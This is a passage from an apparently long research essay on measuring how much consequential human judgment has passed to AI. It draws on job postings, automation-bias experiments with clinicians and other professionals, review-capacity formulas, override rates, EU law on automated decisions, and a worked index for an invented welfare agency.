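Postings also show differences within an occupation that an average would hide. In the Chinese ads, accounting and tax work makes up 68% of the tasks listed for the lowest-paid accountants but 49% for those on 30,000 to 50,000 yuan a month, whose ads include more compliance work and data analysis. Java developers' tasks hardly vary with experience. A single average for each occupation could therefore describe Java developers well but accountants badly.

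With employers' names, researchers can also tell whether companies have rewritten a job or whether different companies are now advertising it.

### Sixty years of demand for decision-making

Deming's study is the closest precedent for using postings to measure judgment. It combines classified ads from three American newspapers for 1960–2000 with Burning Glass data for 2007–2019. An ad counts as requiring decision-making if it contains any of several terms, such as "decision-making", "problem-solving", "judgment", "planning" or "prioritizing". Deming weighted the ads to match the mix of occupations Americans held each year.

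The share of jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6% in 1960 to 34% in 2018, and nearly half of the increase came after 2007. Some of the earlier rise may reflect the switch from short newspaper ads to longer online ones, but the switch can't explain the increase after 2007. The trend was only slightly weaker when Deming held the mix of occupations constant or left out managers, so most of the change happened within occupations.

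Employers also asked for decision-making more often when they required more experience. It appeared in 22% of ads that required no experience and 50% of those that required five years, and the pattern held within the same occupation at the same establishment.

Across occupations, Deming's measure correlates at 0.83 with O*NET's ratings of three related activities, including "Making Decisions and Solving Problems". The keywords therefore seem to capture much the same thing as workers' own reports. Like those reports, they also mix decisions with problem-solving.

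The bigger limitation is that Deming measured demand for a skill, and an employer can want the skill without giving workers much authority, as the British surveys from the 1990s suggest.

### Postings since ChatGPT

Employers now advertise for people who can work with AI agents. In *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, Hatton and Lowney of Lightcast, a company that sells job-posting data, count more than 86,000 postings in 2025 that mentioned such skills, and report that mentions rose by over 280% in a year. Most of these jobs are for engineers who build agents, so the count shows little about how many loan officers or nurses now supervise agents.

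In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used job postings to identify companies that were adopting generative AI. They searched 198.8 million American postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and found 603,152 matches. A language model then picked out 131,845 ads for "integrators", people hired to build generative AI into a company's work. The 10,433 firms that posted these ads made up 3.7% of the sample but about 16% of its employment.

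To check this method, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at how workers described their own jobs on LinkedIn. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions mentioning generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopting firms and 0.7 points at other firms. The method misses what they call "silent" adoption, such as when a loan officer consults a chatbot without the bank's involvement.

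They also matched 355,013 postings from 1,000 firms to O*NET tasks. Within each firm, occupation and level of seniority, they compared how often a task appeared in ads before and after ChatGPT's release:

change = 200 × (share after − share before) / (share after + share before)

A task that fell from 40% of ads to 20% would score −67. At firms that adopted AI, tasks more exposed to AI tended to appear less often in ads for junior staff. For each standard deviation of exposure, the score fell by about 4 points more than at other firms, though this estimate was marginally significant. Ads for senior staff showed no such decline. Researchers could use the same design to track decisions instead of exposed tasks.

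In China, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that occupations more exposed to AI lost a larger share of postings between late 2023 and early 2026, but the remaining ads in those occupations did not drop exposed tasks. Both results could be right, because the Chinese study used broad task categories and averaged over all employers, which could hide a change limited to junior jobs at firms that adopted AI.

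Researchers at Peking University studied vacancies on Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment platform, and found that postings fell more between 2022 and 2024 in occupations with higher exposure to AI, according to Li (2025) in China Daily. A related study, summarised by Gan, linked exposure to higher requirements for education and experience. In Britain, Henseke and colleagues estimate that postings in exposed occupations were 5.5% lower in mid-2025 than expected from earlier hiring patterns.

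In another Zhaopin study, *How is AI reshaping the employment market?*, Zhang and Li (2025) matched vacancies with applications and employers' replies. They report that employers listed more tasks and more complex skills for AI-exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release. These jobs also attracted more applications, and employers responded positively to a smaller share of those applications.

The keywords a study searches for can determine whether demand for judgment seems to be rising. In the talk *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?*, Zhang (2025) said that Chinese employers were asking less for critical thinking and more for problem-solving. Deming's keywords include problem-solving but not critical thinking, so his measure would register only the increase.

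None of these studies proves that AI caused the changes. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that junior postings in exposed occupations fell more than senior ones, but that the gap had opened in 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed. Differences in how suitable jobs were for remote work accounted for the gap. Comparing occupations by exposure alone can therefore mislead. This is less of a problem for Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, which mainly compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not.

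### A measure based on duties

To measure delegated judgment more directly, researchers could ignore requirements such as "sound judgment" and give each duty in an ad one of four codes:

- **Deciding:** choosing between options, with the authority to make the choice final.
- **Reviewing AI output:** checking, correcting or approving what an AI system has produced.
- **Supervising agents:** assigning work to AI agents, monitoring them and stepping in when something goes wrong.
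- **Carrying out instructions:** doing work in which rules or other people have settled the important choices.

The table applies these codes to two invented ads for a loan officer at the same bank.

| Year | Duty | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Interview applicants and collect their documents | Carrying out instructions |
| 2022 | Calculate repayment schedules | Carrying out instructions |
| 2022 | Prepare files for the credit committee | Carrying out instructions |
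| 2022 | Approve or refuse loans up to $50,000 | Deciding |
| 2022 | Agree new terms with borrowers who fall behind | Deciding |
| 2026 | Approve the AI system's recommendations on loans up to $50,000 | Reviewing AI output |
| 2026 | Correct letters drafted by the AI system | Reviewing AI output |
| 2026 | Monitor the agents that collect applicants' documents | Supervising agents |
| 2026 | Agree new terms with borrowers who fall behind | Deciding |
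| 2026 | Explain outcomes to applicants, using the approved script | Carrying out instructions |

Deciding falls from 40% of the duties to 20%, and reviewing AI output rises from zero to 40%. Suppose the 2022 ad also asked for "attention to detail" and the 2026 ad for "excellent judgment". By Deming's keywords, only the 2026 job would then count as requiring decision-making, although its holder has fewer decisions to make.

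Shares can mislead too. If agents had taken over the three 2022 duties coded as carrying out instructions and nothing else had changed, deciding would have risen from 40% to 100% of the officer's duties, even though the officer would still have made the same two kinds of decision. Researchers should therefore report the number of deciding duties as well as their share.

Researchers would then average the codes for each employer and occupation and follow the averages over time. Most employers post too few ads to give a reliable average on their own. With five ads listing five duties each, a 40% share would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, even if the duties were independent of each other. Researchers would therefore need to combine the changes at hundreds of employers.

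The coding may be unreliable. When Chen and colleagues had fourteen language models score the same 100 entries, the models agreed least on how much the work depended on human judgment, trust and accountability (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more on manual skill (0.92). People who know the jobs should check a sample of the codes, especially where an ad doesn't mention that the recommendations come from AI.

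### Why more demand for "judgment" can mean less of it

Suppose two banks each advertised ten loan officer jobs in 2022 and asked for judgment in four of the ads. In 2026, the first bank again advertises ten jobs but asks for judgment in eight of the ads, because AI does the paperwork and officers now negotiate terms themselves. The second bank advertises only two jobs and asks for judgment in both ads, because AI handles standard loans and the recruits will handle the exceptions.

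The share of ads asking for judgment has risen to 80% at the first bank and 100% at the second. But the first bank is recruiting twice as many people to exercise judgment as before, while the second is recruiting half as many. The two recruits at the second bank may have more authority than any officer used to have, so some of the lost influence may have passed to them and some to AI. Their job ads can't show how much went to each.

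Chinese job ads show how a changing mix of jobs can move an average. On Chen and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, the average need to be physically present at work rose by 0.054 between late 2023 and early 2026. About a fifth of that increase came from changes within occupations, and the rest came from a shift in which occupations employers were advertising.

Employers may also ask for more because they have more applicants to choose from. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that requirements rise when workers are plentiful and fall when they are scarce, even within the same firm and job title. If exposed jobs attract more applicants, as they did on Zhaopin, employers could ask for "excellent judgment" without giving workers more decisions to make.

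### What postings miss

A job ad describes the person an employer hopes to hire, not the people who already work there. A bank with 200 loan officers might recruit five in a year. If it installed software that changed what the other 195 decide, its job ads would not show the change.

Job postings probably miss many of the people who set a bank's credit policy, because employers often fill senior posts by promotion or through private recruiters. Managers hold 2.2% of jobs in China's census but account for 1.4% of the postings that Chen and colleagues collected, though this gap may be partly because managers change jobs less often.

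Employers also reuse text. The average description in the Chinese data appeared in six or seven ads. Some of these ads were for separate openings in the same job, but a bank could also keep using an old template that describes officers as approving loans long after software has taken over that decision. The treatment of copies affects the results. An occupation that scored 0.1 higher on exposure lost about 12% more of its share of postings when Chen and colleagues counted every ad, and about 16% more when they counted each distinct text once.

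AI may also be changing how job postings are written. Zhang and Li think the longer lists of tasks and skills in ads for exposed jobs arose partly because AI helped employers describe the work more precisely. A chatbot might also add "exercise sound judgment" to an ad for a job that hasn't changed. Researchers could estimate this effect by having chatbots write ads from fixed lists of duties and counting the phrases they add.

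Some advertised jobs never get filled, and some ads repeat an earlier vacancy. Linking ads to résumés can help identify these cases. Hosseini and Lichtinger had both kinds of data and excluded the 1% of firms with the most postings per hire, many of which were recruiting for other employers.

The most serious gap appears when a bank delegates a function completely. If software handles every loan application, the bank stops advertising for loan officers and drops out of the data for that occupation. The average would then cover only the remaining human jobs, as in O*NET's surveys, and could show no loss of judgment.

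Such gaps can affect results substantially, judging by the Chinese study. Chen and colleagues initially left out occupations with fewer than 1,000 ads in either period. When they included these, along with occupations that had appeared or disappeared, the relationship between exposure and lost postings became about 60% steeper. Researchers could look for employers that stop advertising for a role soon after hiring AI integrators, but a hiring freeze, merger or outsourcing contract would leave the same gap.

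## Is the person who approves AI output still deciding?

A bank that hands all its lending to software disappears from the data on loan officers. But if it keeps one officer to approve the software's decisions, O*NET still lists loan approval as part of the job, the bank may still advertise for someone to do it, and the officer can truthfully report in a survey that they approve loans every day. All of this is true even if the officer would sign whatever the software proposed. Such an approval is nominal, because the officer keeps formal authority over the loan while the software has the real authority.

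Whether an approval is nominal depends on what the person would have done if the AI had proposed something else, and nobody normally sees that. An officer who agrees with a recommendation after studying it for an hour leaves the same signature as one who clicks without reading. Better task descriptions or larger samples wouldn't close this gap in the evidence. The gap probably matters most for high-stakes decisions, because laws and employers tend to insist on human approval for those.

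Researchers can get around the problem by giving people wrong advice and watching what they do. Several have recently done this with professionals.

### What people do when the AI is wrong

In a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors who got error-free advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's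 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases, so they weren't simply approving whatever they saw. But they kept it far less often when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer (8 of 23 cases) than when no source seemed to support it (23 of 25). These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder.

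The same study shows why published rates of reliance on AI are hard to compare. Physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 decisions, or 3% of the total. But when the AI wrongly contradicted them, they gave up the right answer 35% of the time. A rate based on all decisions can make deference look rare just because the AI was seldom wrong.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment about 7% of the time. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later while seeing an AI system's estimates. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

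Rosbach and colleagues also describe a standard measure of how far advice moves someone:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice made no difference, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. In earlier research, people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice. In a related statistical model, the pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. A human sign-off can therefore be anything from an independent decision to a nominal approval, but task data record every sign-off as human.

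The largest effects come from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the researchers invented the suggestions, the experiment shows how strongly people can defer but not how often they do in hospitals.

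People seem to defer less when they do their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite signs that it is wrong, in nine studies but not in four others. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, whereas many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake. Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of their responses, compared with 9.0% for the general public.

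Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes if correcting them took extra work. A bank creates the same obstacle if its officers have to write a justification when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one.

### When review improves decisions

Human review can catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

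AI also often improves the decisions of the people who use it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. Compared with the same pathologists' unassisted diagnoses, 9.1% changed from wrong to right and 0.6% became less accurate. In Chanda and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

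These gains show that AI helped the doctors, but not that the doctors improved on the AI. Chanda and colleagues' published counts imply that the AI's answers were right in 87.5% of the same decisions. Physicians who accepted every answer would therefore have scored about five points higher than those who used their own judgment. Nominal approval can be more accurate, as Davidson's objection to treating every handover as a harm would suggest, even though the person has stopped deciding.

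There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether specialists copied assessments that a chatbot had prepared for them. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of specialists who had received no assessment, so there was no sign of wholesale copying. But a specialist who accepted a sound assessment without thinking might have written much the same note as one who had worked it out alone.

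### How much can people check?

Reviewers who want to check everything may not have time. Gan expresses this as a formula for the share of outputs that can be checked:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG), up to a maximum of 1

Here m is the share of outputs that software can check, V is the time reviewers have, κ is the time they need for each output, and G is the number of outputs. In Gan's earlier illustration, where m is 0.2 and V / (κG) is 0.5, the total share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Doubling the number of outputs cuts it to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

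The bank could hire twice as many reviewers or improve its checking software. Raising m from 0.2 to about 0.47 would bring the checked share back to 0.6, but people would check only 13% of the outputs, compared with 40% at the start. A company could truthfully report that it checks the same share of outputs as before, even though machines now do most of the checking.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the total number of changes had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

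| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If each reviewer had time to comment on only a fixed number of changes, the human part of Gan's formula would predict that the share of changes reviewers commented on would fall from 39% to about 19%. The actual share fell to 21%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, though this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed. Approval without comment may also still be a real decision, since a reviewer may read the code carefully and have nothing to add.

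Gan's formula includes whether someone checks an output, but not how well they check it. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, Gan found that papers still received about four reviews each as submissions grew, but the reviews had become shorter since 2022 and the reviewers less confident. A count of completed reviews would not show these changes.

### Where reviewers come from

The formula takes the number of reviewers as given. In the long run it depends on training, because in Gan's model, as mentioned earlier, people learn to evaluate work by doing it. A person's skill as an evaluator fades a little each period and grows with the execution work they do. The number of senior evaluators follows a separate rule:

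seniors next year = (1 − d) × seniors this year + p × juniors hired L years ago

Here d is the share of seniors who leave each year, p is the share of juniors who become seniors, and L is the number of years that takes. Suppose a bank has 100 senior officers, 3.3% leave each year, and newly promoted juniors exactly replace them. If the bank then halves its junior hiring and training takes ten years, it will still have 100 senior officers for those ten years. The number then falls towards 50, but takes about another 21 years to reach 75.

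Much of this is untested. The number of seniors would fall in any model where they start as juniors. The distinctive claim is that each remaining senior would also become a worse judge, and Gan's data end in 2025, too early to test that. A test for an early fall in young people's employment found none, though it couldn't detect reduced hiring into an occupation. The occupational data don't test the checking formula either. People might also find other ways to learn to evaluate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, recommends that reviewers regularly practise the task without AI, which could preserve some of the skill but would take up some of the time saved.

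### Override rates and review times

The easiest measure of review at work is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that people reject or change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing it with the AI's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides an AI known to make errors isn't really reviewing. This reasoning is sound over a long enough period. If the AI makes errors in 1% of cases, even a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of finding nothing to override in 50 cases, but a chance below 1% in 500 cases.

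A low override rate can simply mean that the system is good. Suppose software makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 loan applications. A careful officer finds and overrides all of them, for an override rate of 2%. A careless officer who rejects 20 recommendations at random has the same rate but will probably catch none of the mistakes. If a better version of the software makes only two mistakes, the careful officer's rate falls to 0.2%, even though the review is just as thorough.

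A high override rate does not guarantee good oversight. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some got advice from an AI system that took gender and nationality into account, some from one that ignored both, and some got no advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the discriminatory system shifted their choices against women and Italians. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, and most would have earned more by following it.

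People can also leave an output unused for reasons unrelated to scrutiny. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them, but the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. And someone who repeatedly sends work back may not understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that AI companies' figures on how often staff intervene don't distinguish people who understood the code from those who only saw that it had failed.

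Review time is most informative when it is too short for the task. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers approving an AI system's military targets in as little as twenty seconds, which they used mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Nobody could examine the reasons for a strike in that time. Twenty seconds may be enough to check a date on a form, however, so an employer needs to know how long a competent reviewer takes for each task.

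Long review times are more ambiguous because they can include time spent waiting in a queue as well as time spent thinking. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from their first human review to acceptance, but the share of changes that received any written comment fell during the same period.

### Planted errors and changed recommendations

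A more direct test is to plant an error and see whether the reviewer catches it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests this as a way to detect rubber-stamping. A bank could add a few applications with forged payslips to an officer's queue, each with an AI recommendation to approve it, and remove the applications before any money moved.

How well reviewers do on a test depends heavily on which errors the testers choose. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily identified faulty code when it visibly failed, but when it passed the available checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A test that used only obvious errors would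 have made these reviewers look much better than they were.

A commenter on the forum post adds that planted errors mostly cover failures someone has already thought of. They also leave out institutional problems, such as managers who ignore a correctly reported error because they fear liability. Small tests are also imprecise, so a reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Reviewers who know that tests are common may pay more attention, which is good for the bank but makes the results a poor guide to banks that don't run tests.

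For consequential judgments, the rules and facts don't settle the right answer, so there may be no error to plant. Instead, people can record their own decision before they see the AI's, as both *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommend. The bank can then count how often officers change their decision after seeing the AI's. It can also have officers review borderline applications with randomly assigned recommendations, in an exercise that doesn't affect real applicants. If they approve 90% of those marked "approve" and 20% of those marked "refuse", the recommendation moved their approval rate by 70 percentage points. If they simply signed off on every recommendation, the difference would be 100 points. Both methods take time, so employers would probably use them only on a small random sample of cases.

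### Records of real decisions

Few employers publish the results of such tests, but some public records show whether a machine made a decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms have to give reasons when they remove or restrict content, and they submit these statements to the DSA Transparency Database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, describes two fields in the database, one for whether software detected the content and one for whether the decision was automated. Researchers can use these fields to find cases where software flagged a post and a person decided how to handle it, and track the share of these cases on each platform over time.

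Approval could be nominal in those same cases, and the database can't show whether it was. The platform fills in the form itself, and a moderator who confirms every flag within two seconds still counts as a human decision-maker on it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which examines what a record needs to preserve, finds that the database's format names the platform but not the role or body that decided, and contains too little to reconstruct the decision. The paper doesn't call this a defect, because the database has to exclude personal data. The database also covers only restrictions, so a post that software examined and left online produces no statement.

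Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. The Netherlands has a national register, and the British government has a standard format for departments to describe their tools, including how staff take part in the decisions. The entries describe systems rather than individual decisions, so a register might show that an official reviews every suspected case of benefit fraud, but not that the official agreed with the software in 9,990 of 10,000 cases. Governments could add such counts, along with the results of appeals. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that people may not appeal if they don't know how or fear the consequences, so governments would need to interpret the number of appeals carefully.

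### What counts as a human decision in law?

European law has to deal with nominal approval because companies could otherwise avoid rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is explicit consent, but people who consent can still ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

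The word "solely" in Article 22 is hard to interpret. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token human gesture doesn't stop a decision from counting as solely automated. The reviewer has to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These conditions resemble those for substantive approval described earlier, but they mostly concern what the reviewer is able to do. A loan officer could have full authority to refuse recommendations and never refuse one.

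In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered influence more directly, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the lender might be unable to explain the score, and the company that could explain it would have no duty to do so. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

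Researchers could borrow this approach to measure delegated judgment by counting how often the outcome follows the score, regardless of who signs off on it. One advantage of the legal test over an override rate is that it applies whether lenders follow the score blindly or because it is accurate. But the court set no numerical threshold for what counts as drawing strongly on a score, so researchers would have to choose one.

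*Better together* cites SCHUFA as one of two rulings in which the court linked human intervention to fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that a human reviewer makes decisions fairer by default. The EU's AI Act recognises part of this problem. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act mandates human oversight of high-risk systems and requires their providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had been trained to evaluate AI critically.

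## How would an index of delegated judgment be calculated?

Even if researchers could test at every employer how often human approval is nominal, they would still have to combine the results for thousands of tasks into one figure. The hypothetical index below shows one way to do this, and the numbers in its worked example are invented.

index = Σ(E × t × j × s × d) / Σ(E × t × j × s)

The sums run over all tasks in all occupations, and each letter stands for one quantity:

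- E is the number of people employed in the occupation.
- t is the share of their working time that the task takes.
- j is the task's judgment content, from 0 if rules and facts settle every choice to 1 if they settle almost none.
- s is the task's stakes, from 0 to 1.
- d is the delegated share, meaning how much of the task has passed to AI, including decisions that a person approves only nominally.

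The denominator adds up all the judgment in the workforce, and the numerator adds up the part that AI exercises. The formula multiplies judgment by stakes because a task involves consequential judgment only if it has both. A payroll clerk who copies account numbers has no discretion, so the judgment rating j is 0 and the task adds nothing to either sum, however much damage a mistake could do. If the formula averaged the two ratings instead, the task would still count.

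Anthropic's published measure of "effective AI coverage" has a similar structure. It estimates how much of a worker's day Claude could complete successfully, weighting Claude's success rate at each task by how long the task takes and how often it occurs. Data entry workers score near the top even though only two of their nine tasks appear in Claude's records, because one of the two fills most of their day. An index of delegated judgment would replace the success rate with the delegated share and add weights for judgment and stakes, so data entry would count for very little.

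### Where the numbers would come from

| Term | Possible source | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | National labour statistics | Omits work that only AI does |
| Task share | Bouquet and Sheffi's estimates | Cover 11,775 of O*NET's roughly 18,000 tasks |
| Judgment content | Language models' ratings of task descriptions | Raters often disagree about discretion |
| Stakes | O*NET's ratings of the impact of decisions | One rating for each occupation, not each task |
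| Delegated share | None | Nobody collects it across employers |

Anthropic's measure of observed use, which is based on usage records, can't fill the last row. Mouchel and colleagues write that it counts a task only if the task appears at least 100 times in the sampled records and has an exposure score of at least 0.5 from Eloundou and colleagues. A task that qualifies gets between half and full credit, depending on how automated the use was. A task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed in 2023 therefore scores zero, however often people now give it to Claude. Only 7.6% of tasks score above zero. The measure also can't show what proportion of a task has passed to AI, since a hundred conversations about loan applications could be a tiny fraction of the country's lending decisions.

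Employers would have to supply the delegated share. For a task that consists of decisions, they could calculate it as

d = a + (1 − a) × n

where a is the share of decisions that AI makes with no person involved, and n is the share of the remaining decisions in which human approval is nominal. An employer's own logs should show a. Estimating n requires the kind of test in which reviewers see randomly assigned recommendations.

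### An invented welfare agency

A hypothetical welfare agency has 100 caseworkers and 5 finance chiefs, each with two tasks. A task's weight is E × t × j × s.

| Task | Employment | Time | Judgment | Stakes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers keep records | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.80 |
| Caseworkers decide eligibility | 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 25.60 |
| Finance chiefs write reports | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
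| Finance chiefs approve budgets | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.25 |

The weights add up to 29.80. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the records and reports. The delegated weight is 0.8 × (1.80 + 0.15) = 1.56, so the index is 1.56 / 29.80, or 5.2%. The agency has delegated 47.6% of its working time. A reader could conclude from the time figure that AI runs nearly half the agency, although people still make every eligibility and budget decision.

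Suppose that caseworkers approve half of their eligibility decisions only nominally. The delegated weight rises by 12.80 and the index rises to 48.2%. Staffing and job descriptions are unchanged, and the time figure is still 47.6% if it counts every sign-off as human work. Eligibility decisions make up 86% of the total weight, so the index depends mostly on d for that one task, and no existing source provides that value.

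### What happens when the caseworkers leave

In another version of the example, every human approval is real, but AI handles 60% of cases without a caseworker and 60 caseworkers leave. The result depends on whether the index uses current employment or that of a base year before the change.

| Situation | Current employment | Base-year employment |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 80% of records and reports | 5.2% | 5.2% |
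| Half of eligibility approvals are also nominal | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| AI handles 60% of cases alone and 60 caseworkers leave | 5.2% | 57.5% |

With current employment, the index stays at 5.2% because the remaining 40 caseworkers divide their work with AI as before. The cases that AI handles alone no longer count in either the numerator or the denominator. If the last 40 caseworkers also left, the index would cover only the finance chiefs and would fall slightly, to 5.0%, even though AI would be making every eligibility decision.

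Base-year weights are better for measuring lost influence because they keep the original 100 caseworkers in the calculation. AI now makes 60% of the eligibility decisions. It also keeps all the records for those cases and 80% of the records for the rest, or 92% of all records. The delegated weight is therefore 15.36 + 1.66 + 0.12 = 17.14, which is 57.5% of the total weight.

Base-year weights also have problems. If 60 caseworkers left because unemployment had fallen and fewer people were claiming benefits, no judgment would have passed to AI. Researchers therefore can't infer delegation from staff numbers and need a record of whether people or AI handled the cases. The weights also go out of date as work changes. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem, so they periodically update the basket of goods they price. Publishers of a judgment index could update its weights about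 every five years, as long as they calculated the index for the changeover year with both sets of weights and showed the difference.

### Counting hours, decisions or money

Weighting by working time gives the finance chiefs little influence on the index. If they handed all budget approval to AI, the index would rise by only 7.6 percentage points, even though the budget determines how much the agency can pay anyone.

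Counting decisions instead of hours would make this worse. If the caseworkers decide 50,000 claims a year, each worth $6,000, and the finance chiefs approve 50 budgets of $6 million each, both tasks distribute $300 million. The table compares only these two tasks, and its last row uses the money involved in place of both working time and the stakes rating.

| Basis for weights | Budget approval's share of the judgment |
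|---|---|
| Working time | 8% |
| Number of decisions | 0.1% |
| Money involved | 53% |

Weighting decisions by money reflects how much depends on a budget, but it counts the same dollars twice, once when a chief approves the budget and again when a caseworker pays the claim. It also leaves out decisions whose main effects aren't financial, such as taking a child into care.

General robustness tests may not reveal this problem. Bouquet and Sheffi tried a different conversion of O*NET's frequency answers, in which an hourly task counts 100 times as much as a yearly one instead of 2,080 times as much. The original task shares explained almost 97% of the variation in the new ones. But the weight of a yearly task relative to an hourly one rose about 21-fold, which could matter a great deal for a bank's credit policy. Similarly, when Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño gave every task within an occupation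 equal weight, their global estimate of delegable work rose only from 35.2% to 38.6%. Delegable tasks are common, so their estimated share changes little when the weights change. Consequential judgment may be concentrated in a few rare tasks, which would make an index of it more sensitive to their weights.

Working time is probably the most practical basis for the main figure because the data already exist. But it would be a mistake to rely on it to measure decisions such as setting a budget, closing a school or changing a credit policy. Researchers could list these decisions separately and report who makes each one, without averaging them.

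### Multiplying ratings

The formula treats a judgment rating of 0.8 as eight times as much judgment as a rating of 0.1. People and language models can often rank two tasks by how much judgment they involve, but they have no basis for concluding that one involves eight times as much as the other. The ratings are ordinal, so their order is informative but the distances between them may not be.

We can test how much this matters by replacing every judgment and stakes rating in the example with its square root, which brings the ratings closer together, or with its square, which spreads them apart. Neither change affects the order of the tasks on either scale.

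| Version of the ratings | AI does 80% of records and reports | Half of eligibility approvals are also nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Square roots | 19.4% | 54.7% |
| Original | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Squares | 0.3% | 44.6% |

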